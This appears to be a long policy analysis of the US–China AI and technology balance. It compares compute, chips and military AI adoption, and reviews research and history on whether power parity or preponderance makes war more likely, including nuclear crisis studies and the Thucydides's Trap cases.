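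How Chinese developers keep up affects whether they could take the lead. According to CFR, the White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken from American models. Taking data this way is a form of distillation, in which a company sends another company's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A developer that relies on distillation can follow closely at low cost, but would need other methods to take the lead.

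### The gap in computing power

The American lead is much larger in compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent, according to Epoch AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* derives a Chinese share of around 11 percent from other Epoch data. That figure measures electrical power rather than calculations, so it probably overstates China's share of computing performance, because Chinese chips perform fewer calculations per watt.

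Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the computing power of one of China's largest AI sites, which the technology company Huawei built in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and worked out how much heat these could remove, and so how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips the site probably held. They estimated that the site had the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used American chip, with a 90 percent confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had about 14 times as much.

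Both sites are still growing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents by late November, which would reduce Horinger to about 5.5 percent of that. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, another building due to start running there in December would raise Horinger's total to 104,000, bringing it back to about 7 percent.

Comparing two sites does not show how the two countries compare, and Huawei's may not be the largest in China. In July, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relayed a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a site that uses only Chinese chips and has several times Horinger's power capacity. Z.ai had switched on only part of it. Cottier and Bye, who published in November after a broad search, thought that only two other Chinese sites were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Estimates of Chinese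 capacity need some caution because published figures for the country's data centres differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

China is shorter of AI chips than of buildings or electricity. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China, against 56 in the United States. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's best chip has roughly a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so its total output of computing power is about 25 times smaller. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030, partly because export controls keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Huawei is also limited by its supply of high-speed memory.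 Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind for its chips in 2026, but expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

At Harvard, Sullivan said that China makes about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia. That figure is close to Huawei's share when measured by computing power, but Huawei makes closer to a quarter as many chips as Nvidia. He added that smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres raise China's effective share to almost 40 percent. The Crimson's report gives no method for this number. Epoch's figures for May 2025 suggest a much lower share, with China having about a fifth as much cluster performance as the United States.

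The United States leads in designing and using AI chips, but not in making them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Most of the American advantage in compute therefore depends on factories in Taiwan, 160 kilometres from the Chinese coast.

### Other technologies

AI is the field most favourable to the United States. *Tech Edge* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, sorts technologies into four types by how widely they apply and how hard they are to make.

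| Type | Examples | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Stack | AI, advanced chips | The United States |
| Precision | Jet engines, chipmaking machines | The United States in jet engines |
| Production | High-end machine tools | The European Union and Japan |
| Base | Rare earths, batteries, steel | China |

The types of advantage depend on each other. An advantage in chip design is less secure than it looks because chipmaking needs processed rare earths, and China processes 90 percent of the world's supply. CSIS argues that the United States is strong at research but weak at the engineering, testing and scaling-up that turn a laboratory result into a factory product.

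A laboratory at the University of Texas developed the material for lithium iron phosphate batteries in the 1990s, and an American company, A123 Systems, tried to build a business on it. A123 went bankrupt in 2012 and a Chinese company bought it. Chinese factories now make nearly all of these batteries. The military consequences became visible in October 2024, when Beijing sanctioned Skydio, an American company that supplied drones to Ukraine. Skydio depended on a Chinese battery supplier and had to ration customers to one battery per drone.

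The Critical Technology Tracker, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), seems to show the United States in a far worse position. In ASPI's December 2025 update, China led in 66 of 74 technologies and the United States in the other eight. Two decades earlier, the United States had led in 60 of the 64 technologies that ASPI then followed. The tracker measures research, by calculating each country's share of the most-cited 10% of papers published on each technology over five years.

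Highly cited papers are a poor guide to what a country can build. In 2023 ASPI credited China with almost half of the leading papers on advanced aircraft engines, including hypersonic ones. Yet CSIS found that China still had no certified commercial jet engine in flight, although its government had made this a priority for years. Engine makers learn much of what they know through decades of production and testing, and they keep it secret. Paper counts also mislead in AI, because American companies publish little about how they train their best models. ASPI treats the papers as an early sign of future strength, which is more plausible. Civil certification is also a limited measure of military capability, since China's J-20 fighters fly with Chinese engines that don't need a civil regulator's approval.

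The United States tested hypersonic weapons early, but China deployed them sooner. The US Army successfully flew a hypersonic glide vehicle in 2011, more than two years before China's first known test of one. China showed its DF-17 missile, which carries such a vehicle, at a parade in 2019 and soon had it in service. The US Army repeatedly postponed its own missile, Dark Eagle, after cancelled tests. The American task was harder because American planners wanted missiles with conventional warheads, which must be more accurate than nuclear ones. They had also given the technology less priority for years. In 2024 an American intelligence analyst told Congress that China had the world's leading hypersonic arsenal.

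### Spreading a technology matters more than inventing it

Even a secure lead in invention may not make a country more powerful. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied why some countries gained more than others from three industrial revolutions. He found that the larger gains came from spreading a general-purpose technology, one with uses in almost every industry, through the whole economy. Dominating the most important new industries, a common explanation for these gains, mattered less.

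In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in new fields such as synthetic chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers adopted in one industry after another with the help of large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan took the lead in making memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. But American firms used computers in more parts of the economy, and again had more people trained to use them.

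If AI follows the same pattern, a few months' lead in models will matter less than the number of engineers who can adapt them to hospitals, factories or supply depots. In a 2023 article, *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power*, Ding argued that measures of research exaggerate China's strength because its economy is much worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it.

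CSIS reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Ding about the United States, which it says "invents, but diffusion lags". The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because CSIS is mainly concerned with mass-producing inventions, while Ding looks at how widely firms use them. China's factories have also adopted some technologies very fast. China is ahead in robots, according to Stanford figures summarized by Caixin Global.

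Cheap open-weight models could help China spread AI quickly at home and abroad. In AISI's tests, an attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's earlier models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But another Chinese model, Kimi K3, cost nearly as much per task as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026). Kimi K3 also needs specialized chips that mostly come from American companies.

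Ding's evidence comes from three cases that each took decades. AI software can reach millions of users within days, without the new factories and wiring that electricity required, so its effects may come sooner. Ding's argument would also be weaker if AI sped up its own development enough for a small lead to grow quickly.

### Why armies adopt technology at different speeds

Ding and Allan Dafoe applied this reasoning to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023). They found that electricity changed warfare gradually, through many separate uses, and that countries with a broad base of industrial skills gained most. They expect AI to work the same way.

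Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on emerging technologies at the Pentagon, offers a more specific theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). In what he calls adoption-capacity theory, a military's ability to adopt an innovation depends on how much money the innovation requires and how much the organization has to change. Expensive innovations spread slowly and favour rich states. Even a rich state can fail to adopt innovations that require new careers, training and ways of fighting, because officers who rose under the old system have reasons to protect it.

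The aircraft carrier shows the difference between inventing a weapon and adopting it. In 1918, Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flat deck. But for years the Royal Navy saw carriers mainly as support for its battleships, and the air force controlled the aircraft. The United States and Japan started later but learned to use carriers as the main striking force, and by the Second World War they were well ahead.

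AI requires both money and organizational change, and the organizational change is harder to copy than the technology. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, but using one can be cheap, especially if its weights are public. In a 2018 article on AI and the balance of power, Horowitz expected military advantages to be short-lived if they came mostly from commercial technology, because rivals could buy or copy it. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a military chatbot from Llama, an open-weight model made by the American company Meta.

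**The United States and Maven.** The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. Maven is now a system, built mainly by the software company Palantir, that combines information from satellites, drones and other sources to help officers choose targets. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University described how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps learned to use it. Soldiers and engineers tested the system in repeated exercises and changed both the software and the corps's procedures. Eventually, about 20 people could do targeting work comparable to that of some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Reaching that point took years of practice, as Horowitz's theory would predict.

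American forces used Maven on a much larger scale in the 2026 war with Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. During the war, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek reports that American officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that had been ignored. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not published its findings. If outdated intelligence was the cause, a better model would not necessarily have prevented the strike, but a slower process with more checks might have.

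Maven shows that the United States can use AI in war on a scale that no other country has publicly matched, but it is weaker evidence that AI wins wars. American forces would have been far superior to Iran's without it, and months later the conflict was still unresolved. China might also do things that Iran could not, such as attack the satellites and communications Maven depends on.

The American military's access to the best models is not assured either. Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that private companies now drive AI invention, which was not true of nuclear physics or space technology. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and labelled the company a supply-chain risk while American forces were using its Claude model in operations against Iran.

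China's People's Liberation Army has treated "intelligentized" warfare as a central goal since at least 2019. In *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025), Reuters examined hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records and found wide interest in DeepSeek's models. Norinco, a state arms company, had presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek to drive itself. Researchers at a university in Xi'an said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners.

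Patents, tenders and a demonstration vehicle show what the PLA wants, but they reveal much less about what its units can do. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, reviews dozens of Chinese-language articles by military and defence-industry specialists. Many of these specialists doubted that the PLA had the data, networks and testing methods to use AI reliably, and some worried that commanders would trust it too much or too little.

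The PLA is harder to judge on organizational change. It has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has had few chances to find out which of its methods fail. In 2024 Xi dissolved the force for space, cyber and electronic warfare, which he had created less than nine years earlier, and divided its work among new forces. Xi has also removed many senior officers, including one of his two top generals, He Weidong, in 2025. Frequent reorganization could mean that the PLA adapts more readily than older bureaucracies. But officers who fear a purge may be reluctant to experiment or to report that an expensive system does not work.

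### What a lead of some months can buy

Large weapons programmes move far more slowly than AI. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office found that major American programmes take almost 12 years on average to deliver even a first usable version. If both sides need years to build an aircraft and train its crews, a six-month lead in models will rarely decide which side has the better aircraft. Most weapons also don't need a frontier model. A missile that must recognize a ship has to do it quickly, on a small chip and without a connection to a data centre, so an older, smaller model may be good enough.

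A military with suitable networks and trained staff can replace the AI model in its planning, logistics and intelligence software with a better one in weeks. Compute may then matter more than model quality, because a country with several times as many chips can run more copies of a model to search satellite images or compare plans. Its armed forces would have to compete with civilian users for those chips, however. China could probably still find enough chips for its most urgent military tasks, since even a small share of its total would provide a lot of computing power.

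A short lead could most clearly help in cyberattack and cyberdefence. American models could take full control of a target in about half the Chrome cases, while Kimi K3 could do so in none. For a few months, the side with the better model might find flaws in its rival's systems that the rival could not, and repair flaws in its own. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Some of the advantage could outlast the gap in models, because a secret flaw stays useful until someone else discovers or repairs it. But a military network would have many active defenders, unlike the simulated company network, which had none.

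Better AI models and more compute cannot quickly replace missiles, ships and drones lost in a long war. Kroenig's own example of a surprise attack involves masses of cheap drones, which require not only AI but also batteries, motors and factories, where China is strongest. China also makes more steel than the rest of the world combined.

A short lead is also hard to use for deterrence. Even if Chinese leaders believed the United States had an advantage it had to keep secret, they could reasonably expect the advantage to be gone within a year.

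## Have unequal balances of power been more peaceful than equal ones?

Organski held that clear superiority deters war and equality invites it. If so, past wars should have been more common between states of similar strength. In decades of research, most studies of pairs of states have found this pattern. It is less certain that the pattern holds for countries with nuclear weapons, or that technology has much to do with it.

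### Studies of pairs of states

The usual method is to list pairs of states year by year and compare how equal the two were with whether they fought. To measure power, many researchers use the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from the Correlates of War project, an academic database on wars since 1816. The index averages a state's share of the world total in six categories:

CINC = (total population + urban population + iron and steel production + energy consumption + military personnel + military spending) ÷ 6

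A state with a tenth of the world total in each category scores 0.1. Researchers compare two states' scores, usually as a ratio.

Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) applied this index to pairs of states between 1816 and 1965. Wars broke out less often when one state was at least ten times as strong as the other. But this imbalance ranked only fifth in importance among the six conditions Bremer compared, and being neighbours ranked first. Studies of this kind also include many pairs, such as Bolivia and Nepal, that could hardly have fought whatever the balance of power between them.

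In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler looked only at the strongest powers, measuring their power by national income from 1860 to 1975. They found no wars between these powers in periods when the two sides were unequal, or when they were equal but neither was overtaking the other. When one was overtaking the other, war followed in only five of ten periods, which is a very small sample.

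Moul (2003), in *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989*, also studied great powers, but only those already in a dispute. He argued that earlier researchers had muddled the question by ignoring geography and alliances and by grouping nuclear standoffs with ordinary balances of power. After correcting for this, he found very strong evidence that rough parity encouraged war. The result still depends on the few wars between great powers. And if nuclear standoffs need separate treatment, as Moul thinks, his finding is a poor guide to the US and China, which are both nuclear-armed.

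Fearon's bargaining model suggests why equality might be dangerous. If two sides are nearly equal, a small error about the enemy's strength can make a losing war look like a winning one. Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, combined a bargaining model with data on conflicts and concluded that uncertainty is greatest near parity, which makes militarized conflict more likely. But no data set records how unsure a government was, so a test like this has to infer it. "Militarized conflict" also usually includes threats and shows of force as well as wars.

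Later work has cast doubt on the whole pattern. *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* (2017) finds that the balance between neighbouring states changes little over time and mostly reflects the conditions in which they became independent. For example, two neighbours that emerged from the same collapsing empire might be about equally strong and also have an unsettled border, and they would fight because of the border rather than their equal strength. After accounting for such conditions, the study finds no link between parity and military disputes from 1816 to 2001, and none between parity and wars. This objection applies less to the United States and China, which are not neighbours and whose relative power has changed greatly.

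*Gravitating toward War* (Hegre 2008) finds that large, powerful countries close to each other are the most likely to fight, much as gravity pulls harder on objects that are large and close together. Unequal pairs look more peaceful in Hegre's data. But power also gives a country more ability and more reason to fight, so the risk of conflict rises when one country becomes more powerful while the other does not. If Hegre is right, the United States cannot assume that widening its lead by building up its own strength would make war less likely.

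Distance also complicates the question. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) reports that scholars still disagree about whether parity or preponderance is more likely to trigger military disputes. Its subtitle refers to the "loss-of-strength gradient", the idea that a country's military power tends to weaken with distance from home. American forces would have to cross the Pacific to fight over Taiwan, while Chinese forces would cross a strait. The two countries could therefore be close to parity there even if the United States were much stronger overall.

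Studies of pairs of states can also obscure how big wars begin. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* points out that the First World War started with Austria's declaration of war on Serbia and the Second with Germany's attack on Poland. Both pairs were very unequal, and other major powers joined afterwards. China and Taiwan are also an unequal pair. *Toward A General Understanding of Parity and War* reports that studies comparing the whole international system in different periods find no consistent relationship between the distribution of power and war.

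### Two nuclear powers are an unusual pair

The weaker of two states usually has reason to avoid war because it would probably lose. With nuclear weapons, it might lose on the battlefield and still destroy the winner's cities. The theory of the nuclear revolution holds that the balance of forces stops mattering once both sides are vulnerable in this way. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* describes the main objection, that governments have not behaved as if they believed this. They have kept trying to cancel out their rivals' advantages and to find ways of destroying their rivals' nuclear weapons. But governments can also spend heavily on an advantage that turns out to be useless.

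There are few wars from which to judge. The Soviet Union and China fought on their border in 1969, when the Soviet nuclear arsenal was vastly larger, and most historians think Chinese troops started the fighting with an ambush. Pakistan started the Kargil conflict of 1999 against India, which had a much bigger economy and army. The weaker side moved first in both cases, but both conflicts stayed small, perhaps because nuclear weapons made each government careful.

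CINC is also badly suited to comparing the United States with China. In 2007 it ranked China well ahead, largely because of China's population and heavy industry, although American forces were far superior. None of its six categories measures technology directly, so a country's score could fall if it replaced old steelworks with a chip industry.

### Does a larger nuclear arsenal help in a crisis?

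Two studies published in the same journal in January 2013 seem to reach opposite conclusions. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) found that in crises between nuclear-armed states, the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) found that nuclear weapons did not help states force others to give in.

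Kroenig treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks. Neither government wants a nuclear war, but each can let the danger grow until the other backs down. In simplified form, a government will stand firm only while

p × C < V

where p is the chance of nuclear war, C is the damage such a war would do to its country, and V is the value of what is at stake. A larger arsenal might destroy some of the enemy's weapons before they are launched, which lowers C. If C falls by half, the government can tolerate twice the risk. This works only if the reduction means something to leaders. A president who would not trade one American city for Taiwan has little use for an arsenal that reduces the expected loss from forty cities to twenty.

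A later chapter by Kroenig, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, reports that in the same 52 pairings, the superior side was over ten times more likely to achieve its basic goals. But the pairings come from only 20 crises, and each pair of opponents appears twice, once from each side, so the sample contains much less independent evidence than 52 separate cases would. Only one of the crises, over the Taiwan Strait in 1995–96, was between the United States and China.

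Sechser and Fuhrmann studied compellence, the use of threats to make another state change what it is doing. They argue that a compellent threat works best if the state making it could seize what it wants, or could carry out the threatened punishment with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both, because a government cannot occupy a province with a nuclear missile, and using one would do that government enormous political harm even if nobody retaliated.

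The two studies differ in almost every choice their authors made:

| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| **Cases** | 52 pairings in crises between nuclear-armed states | More than 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001, most by states without nuclear weapons |
| **Advantage tested** | Having more nuclear weapons than the opponent | Having nuclear weapons at all |
| **Success** | The state achieves its basic goals, whether it wants change or wants to prevent it | The target gives in to a demand |
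| **Result** | The superior side wins more often | Nuclear states succeed no more often than others |

The studies' different definitions of success may matter most. Kroenig took his crises from the International Crisis Behavior data, which do not separate threats meant to deter from threats meant to compel, as *Militarized Compellent Threats* notes. If a larger arsenal helps a state resist demands but not impose its own, both studies could be right. The ability to resist matters more for the argument about Taiwan, because the United States would be trying to prevent an attack. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear weapons may be effective for deterrence.

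Downes and Glaser argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that both sides of this debate overlook how states get into crises. A government with a weaker arsenal and little at stake will usually concede before the dispute becomes a crisis. One that stays in despite its weakness probably cares more about the outcome. The opponents in a serious crisis are therefore well matched in combined strength and commitment, and nobody can predict the winner from the balance of weapons. If superiority works mainly by discouraging challenges, its successes will be missing from data on crises.

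Crises also differ in kind. In some, leaders might deliberately use a nuclear weapon first, while in others the main danger is losing control. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that these differences explain why researchers have found no effect, a limited effect or a substantial one, depending on which cases they picked and how they coded them. With so few crises, the coding of one or two can change the result. Counting the Cuban crisis of 1962 as a victory for the larger arsenal leaves out that the United States also had stronger conventional forces near Cuba, and that President John F. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

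### Sixteen rising powers

The best-known historical forecast about the United States and China comes from Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. He named it after the Greek historian Thucydides, who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the rise of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, compiled by Allison's project, lists 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve of them ended in war.

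The 75 percent rate of war in these cases is a poor estimate of the chance of war between the United States and China, though it is tempting to read it as one, as Hanania (2021) observes in a critique of Allison. Even if the 16 cases were a random sample, the usual 95 percent confidence range would run from about 48 to 93 percent. But the sample is not random. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* explains that the researchers tried to find every case, mostly by looking for rivalries that leading historians had described in these terms. Historians write more about rivalries that led to great wars, so this method is likely to miss peaceful ones.

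The method also leaves much to judgement. The Belfer Center concedes that scholars have no agreed measure of national power. A replication project at New York University found no formal definition of "rising" or "ruling" power, and criticized the heavy reliance on a single reference work, *The New Cambridge Modern History*, to settle disagreements. Some of the choices are debatable. The Center lists England as the rising power in the Anglo-Dutch wars of the seventeenth century, but its case file reports that Dutch dominance held. It also lists Sweden as a rising power, though Sweden joined a war in Germany more than ten years after it began.

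Hanania's essay *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* adds that Allison leaves out other possible causes of war. It also notes that Allison accepts in an appendix that the data set is too small for statistics. The cases are more useful for Allison's own purpose, which was to show that war is a serious danger and to learn how some rivals escaped it. His two cases from after 1945, the Cold War between nuclear superpowers and the rise of reunified Germany among allies, both ended without war.

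Only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 in the Correlates of War data meet Allison's criteria. Those six include both world wars, though, so they account for a far larger share of the deaths than of the wars.

### One dominant power still fights

The years after the Soviet collapse come closest to a test of clear preponderance. The political scientist William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that a world with one great power was likely to be peaceful, because nobody could hope to defeat the United States and Washington could settle quarrels among the rest. Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, compared this prediction with the record up to 2011. He added up the years that each great power spent at war:

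- With several great powers, from 1816 to 1945, they spent 18 percent of those years at war.
- With two, from 1946 to 1989, they spent 16 percent.
- With only the United States, from 1990 to 2011, it spent 59 percent.

The last figure represents 13 of 22 years, spent in wars over Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Monteiro attributes this partly to the lack of a rival superpower. During the Cold War, a small state in a dispute with the United States could often turn to the Soviet Union for protection. Without that protection, it may see no choice but to arm itself, perhaps with nuclear weapons, and the United States may attack to stop it. The American war on Iran in 2026 came after his study but resembles the conflicts he describes.

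These percentages make the period since 1990 look worse than it was, because they count a year of the Kosovo war the same as a year of the First World War. They also cover only one country over a short period. Terhalle (2011) replied in *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?* that the period was more peaceful than theorists had predicted, and that Monteiro gave too little weight to domestic politics.

Monteiro agrees with Wohlforth that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one. That is true by definition, but he also accepts that American dominance discouraged rivalry with major powers such as Russia and China. His evidence shows that strategic stability can come with frequent wars against weaker countries, but it does not refute the claim that preponderance protects that stability.

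The absence of a great-power war since 1990 is also not strong evidence that preponderance is more peaceful. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided open war both in the 1950s, when the American arsenal was much larger, and in the 1970s and 1980s, when the two arsenals were roughly equal. Since peace between them lasted through such different balances, something other than the balance probably explains much of it.

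### What technological leads did

Total power is a poor stand-in for technology, so it helps to look at particular technological leads.

Before 1914, Britain led the world in building warships. In the 1890s, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz began building a German fleet that he hoped would force Britain to treat Germany with respect. According to the Belfer Center, the fleet instead frightened British leaders, who outbuilt Germany and moved closer to France and Russia. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much faster and more heavily armed than earlier ones that it made them obsolete. This gave Britain a lead of about three years in the new type of ship, as Germany had its own dreadnoughts in service by 1909. But Britain owned most of the older battleships, and they were now much less valuable.

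Britain still had the larger fleet in 1914, but this did not prevent war and was little help against a German attack through Belgium. German leaders were more worried about Russia, whose growing army Fearon also emphasizes. They expected Russia to take six weeks to mobilize and planned to defeat France before then. The Belfer Center reports that new railways, built with French money, had cut Russian mobilization to about two weeks. Railways were an old technology by then, but their spread in Russia threatened the German war plan more than any new battleship did.

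Britain dealt very differently with the United States in the same years. The American economy passed Britain's in the early 1870s and that of the whole British Empire by 1916. In 1895 a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana brought the two countries close enough to war to cause a panic on the New York Stock Exchange. Then Britain backed down on one issue after another. By the end of 1903 it had accepted American supremacy in the Western Hemisphere, and the Admiralty had quietly left out the American fleet when calculating how many battleships Britain needed.

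Britain had several reasons to give way to the United States. Its navy was still much larger, but Germany was nearer, Canada was hard to defend, and Britain had no other power in the Western Hemisphere to ally with. Many on both sides also felt a cultural kinship. The United States today faces China from a similar distance, but it has treaty allies in Asia. If it gave way as Britain did, Japan and the Philippines would suffer much of the harm.

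The American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 to August 1949, was an extreme technological lead, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control of Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin. When the blockade began in June 1948, the United States had about 50 atomic bombs, and the B-29 bombers it sent to Britain as a warning were not equipped to carry them. The Western powers broke the blockade by flying in food and coal. The monopoly may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the supply planes, but he had other reasons for caution, since World War II had killed about 27 million Soviet citizens. Monteiro points out that Soviet superiority on land also balanced American power.

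In July 1949, American intelligence thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month, ending the American monopoly. In 1950, Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South. A Soviet summary of his talks with the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, lists the new Soviet bomb and the Communist victory in China among the reasons to expect that the Americans would stay out. This is the best evidence in these cases that losing a technological lead can make war more likely. But the United States still had hundreds of bombs when the Soviet Union had only a handful, so a large numerical lead did not prevent the invasion.

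The end of American nuclear superiority around 1970 led instead to negotiations. The Soviet Union had passed the United States in land-based intercontinental missiles, and in 1972 the two governments agreed to a temporary freeze on the number of missile launchers. They also agreed to strict limits on missile defences, which left each side confident that it could retaliate. Spy satellites allowed each side to check the other's missiles without inspectors. The agreements also followed a settlement over Berlin, which had caused the worst crises in Europe, and the Soviet Union wanted better relations with Washington because it feared China. Some critics say parity made Moscow bolder in Angola, Ethiopia and Afghanistan. But Soviet and American troops never fought each other in these wars, and Moscow did not challenge West Berlin again as it had in 1948 and 1961.

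The agreements left out one advantage that the United States had declined to trade away, the ability to put several warheads on a missile and aim each at a different target. The United States began deploying such missiles in 1970. The Soviet Union followed within about five years, and its larger missiles could carry more warheads. By the end of the decade, many American strategists feared that the Soviet Union could use these missiles to destroy American ones in a first strike. Henry Kissinger, who had helped negotiate the agreements, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of multiple-warhead missiles.

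The lead in precision weapons lasted longer. In the late 1970s Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, and William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, put money into guided weapons, stealth aircraft and airborne radar to make up for the Warsaw Pact's much larger number of tanks. This became known as the "offset strategy", and all of these weapons and systems depended on American microelectronics. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the head of the Soviet General Staff, said that new conventional weapons were coming close to nuclear ones in effect. The Soviet Union could not easily copy the American weapons because it struggled to make good chips in large numbers.

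In this case, a rival's top officer saw a technological lead and thought it would matter in a war, as Kroenig's argument requires. It is harder to show that the lead prevented an attack. Many of the weapons were not ready until the 1980s, and they were first used in large numbers against Iraq in 1991. NATO also had thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, and historians have found little sign that Soviet leaders wanted to start a war there. The lead may have done more to convince some of those leaders that their economy could not keep up.

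### Technology compared with total power

Technology and total power often changed independently in these cases. Germany overtook Britain in steel production but not in naval power, and the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity with the United States even though its economy was always much smaller. National income therefore shows a long American preponderance during the Cold War, while the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) shows something close to parity, with the Soviet Union ahead for much of the 1970s and 1980s. Depending on the measure used, the Cold War peace can count as evidence that either unequal or equal balances are more peaceful.

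The statistical studies moderately support the idea that war is less likely between two states when one is much stronger overall. They did not test whether a lead in one technology has the same effect. The historical cases suggest that the effect of a lead depends on the military problem it solves. Precision weapons mattered because they threatened the tank columns a Soviet attack would have relied on. But dreadnoughts could not stop the German army, and atomic bombs were of little use in supplying Berlin with coal during the Soviet blockade.

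Except in precision weapons, the leads were also brief. The Soviet Union caught up in about four years on the atomic bomb and five on multiple warheads, and Germany took three to answer the *Dreadnought*. These weapons took years to design and build, and each lead lasted longer than the American lead in AI models, which is four to eight months by most estimates.

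## How could a shrinking lead bring war closer?

A lead can shrink without a war, as Britain's did when the United States overtook it. War follows only if some government decides that fighting is better than waiting or making a deal. A government could reach that decision in four main ways, each starting with a different actor.

| Route | Who acts | What triggers it | What would block it |
|---|---|---|---|
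| An opening | The challenger | It expects a quick win at a bearable cost | Defences that rule out a quick win, or good reasons to wait |
| Preventive war | The declining leader | It expects a steep and lasting fall | High costs of war, or a slow or uncertain decline |
| Misjudgement | Both sides | Each expects to win | Strength that the other side can see and believe |
| Lost confidence | The leader's allies | They doubt that the leader would defend them | Guarantees they can believe, or the cost of going nuclear |

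### The challenger sees an opening

Kroenig worries that as the American lead shrinks, Chinese leaders will come to believe they could seize Taiwan before the United States could stop them. China would need an advantage near Taiwan that lasts long enough to take the island, and leaders confident enough to rely on it, even if its forces didn't match American forces worldwide.

Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, thinks this confidence is growing. He told a conference in December that China had so far prepared for a "war of necessity" and wanted to be ready for a "war of choice" (Altman 2026, *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing*). If Taiwan declared independence, for example, Beijing might fight a war of necessity even with poor odds. It would fight a war of choice only if it expected to win, so a shrinking American lead matters mainly for wars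 of choice. Paparo was also arguing for more investment in American forces. He said little could deter China's build-up, but American "overmatch" was deterring China from using its forces against Taiwan.

A problem with the argument is that a challenger that is still gaining has a reason to wait, because an attack should be easier next year. It would need a stronger reason to attack sooner. Taiwan might be arming fast enough to offset China's gains, or moving towards independence. Xi is 73 and might want to settle the matter himself, even if a successor would have better odds. He has said twice that the Taiwan question "should not be passed down generation after generation", according to USCC's *Taiwan* (2025), a chapter in the annual report of the commission that advises Congress on China.

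### The leader fights before it weakens

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that great wars usually begin when the state with the strongest military expects to decline and attacks. He distinguishes military power, economic power and potential power, which is the population and resources that a state could later turn into economic strength. He considers a leader most dangerous when it is ahead in military power but behind in the other two, because it cannot expect to recover by waiting. In his account, Germany was in this position relative to Russia in 1914 and the Soviet Union in 1939.

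In Copeland's theory, the number of great powers also matters. If there are several, the leader has to be clearly superior before it attacks, because it may have to fight them all, but if there are only two, it may attack even when they are roughly equal. A declining leader may also take bigger risks in a crisis without wanting a war.

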